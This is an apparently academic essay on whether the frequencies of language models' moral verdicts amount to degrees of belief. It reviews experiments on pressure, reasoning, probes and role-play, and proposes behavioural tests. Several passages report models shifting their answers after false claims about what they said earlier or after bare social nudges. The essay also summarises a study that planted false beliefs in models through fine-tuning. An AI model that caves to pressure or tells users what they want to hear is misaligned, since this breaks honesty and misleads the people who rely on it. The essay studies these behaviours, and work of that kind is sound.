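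In the first experiment, the researchers reminded each model of its usual answer and gave it an argument for another position. If that position was one or two points away, the models' average answers moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance towards it. If it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent. The quality of the arguments, as another model rated it, explained little of this difference. On 17 factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no clear effect of distance. The models' resistance to distant positions resembles the firmness of a settled opinion, but a well-founded credence should respond to the reasons for a distant position, since that position can be right.

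In the second experiment, the prompt falsely stated that the model had already given a particular answer. GPT-4o then gave that answer a higher probability than its usual one in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent when the prompt said that some people thought the position reasonable. For the five least affected models, the rate after the false statement ranged from 12 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 42 per cent for Qwen-3.7-Max. The false statement contains no moral argument, so these changes are poor evidence of belief. They also confirm that consistency within one conversation is weak evidence of a judgement, although the lower rates suggest that this problem is smaller for newer models.

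In the third experiment, a model read arguments from three copies of itself, each with an assigned position. When all three copies disagreed with it, the two least capable models ended up giving their original answer a probability below one half in 91.5 per cent of trials, compared with 41.5 per cent for the five more capable models. Three of these five gained more confidence when one copy agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed. GPT-4o's probability for its original answer rose by 0.27 when one copy agreed, but by only 0.13 when all three did. If the model had treated the copies' opinions as evidence, unanimous support should have raised its confidence at least as much as a split did. The more capable models' stability makes it unlikely that their verdicts are a random lottery, but it is hard to read their probabilities as credences that respond properly to evidence.

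A verdict's frequency may also be a poor guide to how easily it changes. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared models' moral choices under no influence, influence towards one option and matched influence towards the other. The models' original preferences explained only a limited share of the results. The frequencies could still be degrees of belief, since how confident a belief is and how easily it changes can vary independently. But a 70/30 split between "wrong" and "not wrong" doesn't by itself show which verdict a model is easier to persuade of.

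*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) points out that a reliable model must resist misleading pressure but accept valid correction. It applies the same social pressure in helpful and harmful directions, on both moral and factual questions. Experiments that only count changed answers can't distinguish a model that keeps its answer for good reasons from one that would also resist valid correction.

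### When a model may flip a coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made models choose which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The researchers gave each model the same 14 choices 60 times at a temperature of 1, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation, and compared the results with people's choices.

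On average, 17.3 per cent of people chose the less popular patient. The models departed from their own usual choices far less often, in a share of runs that ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training text may still have shaped which patient a model favours, but these frequencies don't reproduce the amount of disagreement among the people surveyed, perhaps because post-training made the models' answers more uniform.

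Some verdicts varied between runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a patient without dependants over an otherwise identical patient with two in 65 per cent of runs. Swapping the two patients' positions changed the model's usual choice in 36 per cent of the questions, all of which compared patients with different numbers of dependants. Its verdicts thus varied on the kind of question where layout also affected its choice, which makes the variation doubtful evidence of moral uncertainty.

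The researchers then added a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Models' difficulty in producing random answers can't explain this, since they only had to choose the coin flip, not simulate it. The result weakens the idea that models would randomise between equally good moral options if they had a way to do it.

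At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did choose the coin almost every time, but this apparent indecision was a by-product of the decoder. The models also produced so much gibberish that the researchers had to resample until they got a clear decision.

Fine-tuning only partly improved how models used the option to flip a coin. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten further decisions per person. The models never chose the coin before training, but often did afterwards. However, more than 60 per cent of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of people's flips. People differ, so nobody could predict every flip, but a model can evidently learn to express indecision at roughly the human rate without learning when a particular person would be undecided.

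### Verdicts after reasoning

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about 100 moral scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered every question three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so its result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

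In each mode, every model answered each of the 100 scenarios three times and gave mixed verdicts on at most seven. A true 70/30 split would produce mixed verdicts 63 per cent of the time, so roughly 11 scenarios at most could have had one. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature 0, which would hide many splits, but Claude and GPT-5.5 ran at their default settings. A 70/30 split on a question like the promise case therefore seems unusual for those two models, with or without reasoning.

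With reasoning off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. Turning reasoning on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. In all five models, reasoning changed the ethical theory named as the basis for the verdict more often than it changed the verdict. This makes it less likely that the verdicts come from stable degrees of confidence in ethical theories, although a model could be confident in a verdict and unsure which theory best supports it.

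Models that reason before answering can still change their verdicts when the instructions change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and found that 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed with the instructions. In the three models whose written reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across all three sets of instructions only 37.9 per cent of the time when the model checked or reconsidered its conclusion under every set, compared with 76.2 per cent when it did so under none.

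The link between unstable verdicts and reconsidering is some of the better evidence for a state of doubt, because reconsidering is another sign of uncertainty. Different models also tended to reconsider the same dilemmas, which suggests that the difficulty of those dilemmas prompted the reconsidering. But reconsidering may itself cause the instability, since each "but wait" adds another point where a randomly sampled word can change the conclusion.

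None of these experiments shows whether a model weighs moral doubt against the stakes. The coin in the kidney experiment is the closest thing to a way of hedging, but the harm from a wrong choice didn't vary independently of the patients' claims. Wasson and colleagues used wrongs of different severity, but they paired wrongs that were about equally grave and asked the models only which was worse. A model with a credence of 0.7 that one wrong was worse would have had no reason to change its answer as both became more serious.

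## What pattern of behaviour would make the frequencies a moral degree of belief?

A 70/30 tally isn't enough to show that a model has a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong, because a lottery, a crowd of speakers who are each certain of their answer, or a high temperature could produce the same tally. Researchers need tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct. The six tests below combine requirements from the theories and experiments already described, none of which proposes the whole set.

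1. The answer frequency stays about the same when the researcher rewords the question or swaps the order of the options.
2. The frequency of affirming a claim and the frequency of affirming its denial, measured with separate prompts, add up to about 1.
3. The frequency changes when the model learns a morally relevant fact or reads a good argument, but not when someone merely presses it to change its answer.
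4. The model hedges when it has to act, and the price it will pay to hedge depends on the stakes.
5. The confidence that the model states in a single run is close to the frequency.
6. In later reasoning and action, the model treats the claim as probable but unsettled.

The fourth test allows exact predictions. Suppose that a wrongful breach has a badness of 1, a needless failure to help the stranger has a badness of *k*, and an infallible adviser will settle the moral question for a price. With a credence of 0.7, keeping the promise has an expected badness of 0.3*k* and breaking it 0.7. Advice would remove whichever of these is smaller, so it is worth 0.3 when *k* is 1, 0.6 when *k* is 2, and 0.7 once *k* exceeds 7/3. An agent that is certain of its verdict would pay nothing, whatever the stakes. (To know that the badness really is 1 or *k* in the model's own estimation, the researcher would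 need something like the earlier comparison with a known chance of a sure wrong.)

The table applies the tests to the promise case. In the column for a decoder effect, the network's probabilities are split about 84/16 in favour of "wrong", and a temperature of 2 flattens this to 70/30.

| Test | Credence of 0.7 | Chosen lottery or tie | Simulated speakers, each certain | Decoder effect | Does it discriminate? |
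|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question or swap the options | 70/30 | 70/30 for a lottery; a tie may go to the first option | 70/30, unless the wording suggests other speakers | 70/30 if the scores hold steady | No, if the split persists |
| Ask in other runs whether the breach is permissible | "Yes" in 30% | "Yes" in 30% if one plan covers both questions | "Yes" in 30% | "Yes" in about 30% | No |
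| Add that the friend released the speaker from the promise | "Wrong" becomes rare | The lottery ends | "Wrong" becomes rare | "Wrong" becomes rarer | No |
| Ask "Are you sure?" | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | No |
| Add that most people who condemn the breach copied one preacher | Moves towards 50/50 if the credence relied on their agreement | 70/30 | About 70/30 | Depends on the scores | Partly |
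| Offer advice at a price | Pays up to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.7 as the stakes rise | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Temperature implies no price | Yes |
| Ask for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict | About 70 in every run | No reason for 70 | Near 100 in 70 runs, near 0 in 30 | No reason for 70 | Yes, in single runs |
| Ask for a plan instead of a verdict | Precautions in every run | Follows the draw and accepts either act | 70 firm plans to keep the promise, 30 to break it | No reason for a 70/30 split | Yes |

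The tests on wording and denial can provide evidence that the frequency isn't a credence, but hardly any that it is. If the frequency drops from 70 to 40 per cent when the options swap places, the two figures can't both measure one stable opinion about promises. If it stays at 70, all four explanations remain possible. Testing whether the frequency responds to reasons doesn't help much either, because a crowd of speakers would respond to them too.

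The adviser, number and plan tests are more useful because they test for doubt within a single run. Researchers need to analyse each run separately. If the certain speakers state 95 in 70 runs and 5 in the other 30, their average is 68, which looks like a moderate credence that none of them has. The request for a number or a plan should also replace the request for a verdict, because otherwise the model may write whatever fits the verdict it has just given. These tests can't distinguish the certain speakers from a model that forms a new, full judgement in each run, since both would give the same results.

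Suppose the model says "wrong" in 70 per cent of runs and "permissible" in 45 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent and so break the laws of probability. Matta and colleagues suggest that if a measure gives such results even when the questions are reworded, the fault lies in the beliefs and not the measurement. That doesn't necessarily follow in the promise case, because a frequency that tracked popular opinion might also stay the same under rewording.

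Some results on pressure are already discouraging. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* reports that on factual questions, nine models followed social nudges towards the benchmark's answer 40.2 per cent of the time on average and nudges away from it 31.8 per cent. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. More capable models were better at distinguishing good nudges from bad ones on factual questions, but not on moral ones. A bare nudge contains no argument, so a model can selectively resist the bad ones only if it already leans towards the right answer. The models seem to have lacked this leaning on moral questions, although some may just have disagreed with the benchmark.

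If a model stated about 70 in every run, paid the predicted prices and planned for both possibilities, it would be reasonable to attribute a credence of about 0.7 to it. But its answer frequencies would measure its credences only if the two matched across many moral claims at one temperature, since a match on the promise alone could be luck. Where the model's other responses indicated a credence of 0.6 or 0.9, for example, its answer frequencies would also have to be near 0.6 or 0.9.

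### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they observe that nobody can really pay a model for winning a bet, and that it might not care about money if they could. But researchers with access to a network can read and alter all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that helps to determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria:

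- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If they are credences, they should do well on a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.
- Coherence: the marks roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
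- Use: the model relies on the marks, in the way one relies on beliefs, to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. Coherence roughly corresponds to the tests on wording and denial, and the adviser and plan tests check for use through behaviour. No behavioural test corresponds to uniformity, which requires that whatever marks "Paris is in France" as true also marks "breaking the promise is wrong". Many theories of belief don't require this. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, arguing that without it, nobody could decode a model's beliefs on a subject where the answers are unknown.

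Accuracy is the hardest of the four to apply to morality. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to settled, unambiguous claims. They exclude "humans have free will" because people still dispute it, so the promise would have to be excluded too. They compare their approach with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. A researcher might likewise start with moral claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and extend the method to the promise once it works on those.

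Undisputed moral claims can't be used to distinguish truth from popularity, because the true ones are also widely believed. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a decoding method could detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". With facts, researchers can at least look for well-documented truths that most people get wrong. With moral claims of this kind, most people would reject the researcher's labels, so the test set would depend on the researcher's own morality.

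One could replace accuracy with reasonableness, as Lewis's principle of charity does, and ask whether the model's moral credences fit the arguments it has encountered. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this standard for factual beliefs because reasonableness is harder to check than truth, and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain why a model succeeds. These objections have little force in the promise case, because truth there is no easier to check than reasonableness, and a model can please its raters by knowing what they think. Reasonableness may therefore be the best available standard for moral claims, and comparing how the model responds to reasons and to pressure is a crude test of it.

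The earlier paper also contains an idea for checking middling credences. The researcher describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then checks whether the decoded credence in drawing a purple ball is 0.4. In a moral version, a guard will open one of ten sealed envelopes and follow the instruction inside. Seven of the instructions are to torture a prisoner and three are to bring the prisoner lunch. The decoded credence in "What the guard is about to do is wrong" should be 0.7. If it were 0.99, there would be little point in using the method on the promise. But success would show only that the method can handle a moral claim when all the doubt is about the facts.

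### Could the model be imitating an uncertain person?

Human writing contains many examples of people who say an act is "probably wrong", look for advice and apologise just in case. A model trained on that writing could reproduce all of this behaviour while playing a role.

Shallow imitation can be detected. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate 15 historical figures and types, using 300 in-character answers for each. The model took on the identity almost every time. The researchers then wrote a false claim that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether, into the model's side of the conversation, and replied that many experts disagreed. The model stood by such claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for claims that were both true and accepted in the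 character's day. On a truth probe scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the false claims rose by only 0.05.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in models, for example that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, and gave them tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Models given the claim only in a prompt used it in their work but often gave it up in a debate, while models fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents usually kept it. So a model can act on a claim that it drops under questioning, and a researcher who looked only at its work on the task could mistake role-play for belief.

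Both experiments test for firm belief, so they would need changes to test for partial belief. Someone who is 70 per cent confident has no reason to defend "wrong" to the end, but their confidence should stay at 70 per cent whether the challenger insists that the breach is obviously wrong or obviously fine. A model that stops playing Darwin can also return to modern science, but it is unclear what it would return to about promises. A researcher could run the tests once without assigning a role and once after telling the model to play an unsure person, then ask it in both cases to drop any role. If only the second set of responses changed, imitation would be a poor explanation of the first.

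Deeper training blurs the distinction between imitating a belief and having it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on a written description of a character and on the character's reflections about itself. Llama then defended the character's false claims 62 per cent of the time, although the probe's reading moved by only about 0.12. If a model's imitation of doubt extended to every report, purchase and plan, and persisted under every challenge, a dispositional theorist would see no difference between imitating the doubt and having it, but a functionalist would still want to know what produced the responses.

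### Evidence from inside the network

Probes are the usual way to look for such a state, and Levinstein and Herrmann found them unreliable. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for other sets of statements, and the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science. When they put "not" into the science statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and another set of negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that accompanies truth in simple sentences.

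Later researchers have largely overcome that failure. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe trained on statements about cities, on translations, and on the negations of both. Across 15 models, the chance that it scored a true held-out statement above a false one ranged from 94 to 100 per cent. Uniformity across subjects is still doubtful. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites work in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones, which suggests that models encode several notions of truthfulness. A probe that works on statements about cities may therefore not work on statements about promises.

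Even an accurate probe might not output the model's own credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts aren't the uncle's opinions, and he goes on buying the wrong shares. A probe likewise learns whatever conversion of the model's internal states makes its own output accurate. One well-known training method, which uses no labels, pushes the output towards 0 or 1, so it would turn 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its denial into 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's confidence.

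There is better evidence that moral verdicts have a common internal cause. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined 14 open models and located the attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that most affected moral answers. Removing these heads eliminated 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from a benchmark, while removing random heads eliminated 1 to 3 per cent. But the heads mattered just as much for judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. They also responded when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question.

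So these heads meet the criterion of use, but they may encode how good or bad something is (importance, in the terms used for human moral judgement) rather than how likely it is to be wrong (certitude). Liga and colleagues also found that many of the internal features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally".

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes to examine moral dilemmas and concludes that a model represents the tension between values rather than a judgement that already resolves it. If this holds for the promise, the network may represent the claims of the friend and the stranger without storing the number 0.7, and the model would form its verdict only as it answers.

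A functionalist would find stronger evidence in an intervention like the earlier one on Gemma, using a direction that tracks the model's stated confidence across many moral claims of similar seriousness. If a small push along this direction changed the stated confidence, the price paid for advice and the plan together, and by consistent amounts, a single state would probably be producing all three.

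### Missing feelings and partial fit

Doubt has a feel that a model may lack. Schwitzgebel defines belief* without requiring experience, and we can define credence* the same way. A model could still show some of what we call surprise by rechecking its reasoning or changing its plan when it meets an argument it had thought unlikely. Anyone who thinks credence requires experience can grant a model that passes every test only a credence*. This makes no practical difference for the hotel robot, because a credence* of 0.7 gives it the same reason to ask for help as a credence of 0.7 would.

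A harder case is a model that passes some tests and fails others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Similarly, a model might state 70 for the promise, pay nothing for advice and change its number when the story switches to the third person. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They also raise the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to such systems.

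They sketch two replies in defence of attributing beliefs. Perhaps each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps a stable agent says different things to please different users. Either reply might justify attributing beliefs, but the frequencies would then no longer measure a moral degree of belief. If every run is a new agent, 100 runs are a survey of 100 agents, and a frequency of 0.7 needn't be any one agent's degree of belief. If the model says what it thinks users want to hear, the 0.7 reflects its guesses about them.

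The tests are still useful when a model's behaviour fits a credence only partly, even if they don't give a yes or no answer. A researcher can report that the model's stated numbers and plans fit a credence between 0.6 and 0.8, but that its purchases of advice fit none. For most purposes, this is more useful than deciding whether the model "really" has a credence, because it shows which of the model's responses one can rely on. In borderline cases, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it has one.

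### Is the frequency dispensable?

A hypothetical model A answers "wrong" in all 100 runs. When asked for a number, it writes about 70 every time. It pays up to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.7 for advice as the stakes rise, and it advises the user to keep the promise but find the stranger some other help. A second hypothetical model, B, answers "wrong" in 70 runs and "not wrong" in 30. In every run it is at least 99 per cent sure of the verdict it gives, and it never pays for advice or takes precautions.

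Model A fits the profile of someone with a credence of 0.7, and model B doesn't. If the whole profile determines the credence, an answer frequency of 0.7 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a credence of 0.7. A's steady answers make sense, because always giving the verdict it thinks likelier gives it the best chance of being right. A model that split its answers as B does but otherwise responded like A would be harder to explain, because it would sometimes give the verdict it thought less likely.

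Answer frequencies could still be evidence of a model's moral credences. If a family of models' answer frequencies had matched the rest of the pattern of behaviour over hundreds of moral claims, a new 70/30 split would be decent evidence of a credence near 0.7. The split would indicate the credence without constituting it, and a change in sampling temperature or a new round of post-training could break the correlation.

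A defender of sampling propensities can accept nearly all of this. Icard replaces Ramsey's readiness to act with a propensity inside the agent, so overt answers needn't vary. Suppose model A privately draws 101 samples, each of which is "wrong" with probability 0.7, and reports the majority. It will say "wrong" practically every time. On this view, researchers should be counting how often the internal process would produce "wrong", rather than how often the final verdict is "wrong".

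A defender who gives this reply has to show where the samples are. When a model answers in a single token, the only random draw is the decoder's, so if model A works like that, its steady 0.7 must exist in some other form. When a model reasons at length, or software collects several drafts, there are multiple draws to count. If the hypothesis is right, A's verdicts should start to split 70/30 when the researcher cuts the process down to a single draft. Icard also limits the account to intuitive judgements. A doctor who consults statistics and works out the odds of a throat infection step by step has subjective probabilities too, but Icard doesn't claim that they are sampling propensities. A model that writes two thousand tokens of argument about a promise may have more in common with the doctor.

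Even where the samples exist, their proportion is a credence only if it meets Icard's three conditions about viewpoint, evidence and action. To check these conditions, a researcher would have to run most of the same tests, by varying the reasons, raising the stakes and watching what the model does. The sampling theory may explain how a model comes to behave like someone who is 70 per cent confident, but researchers still need evidence from its behaviour to show that the samples amount to that degree of confidence.
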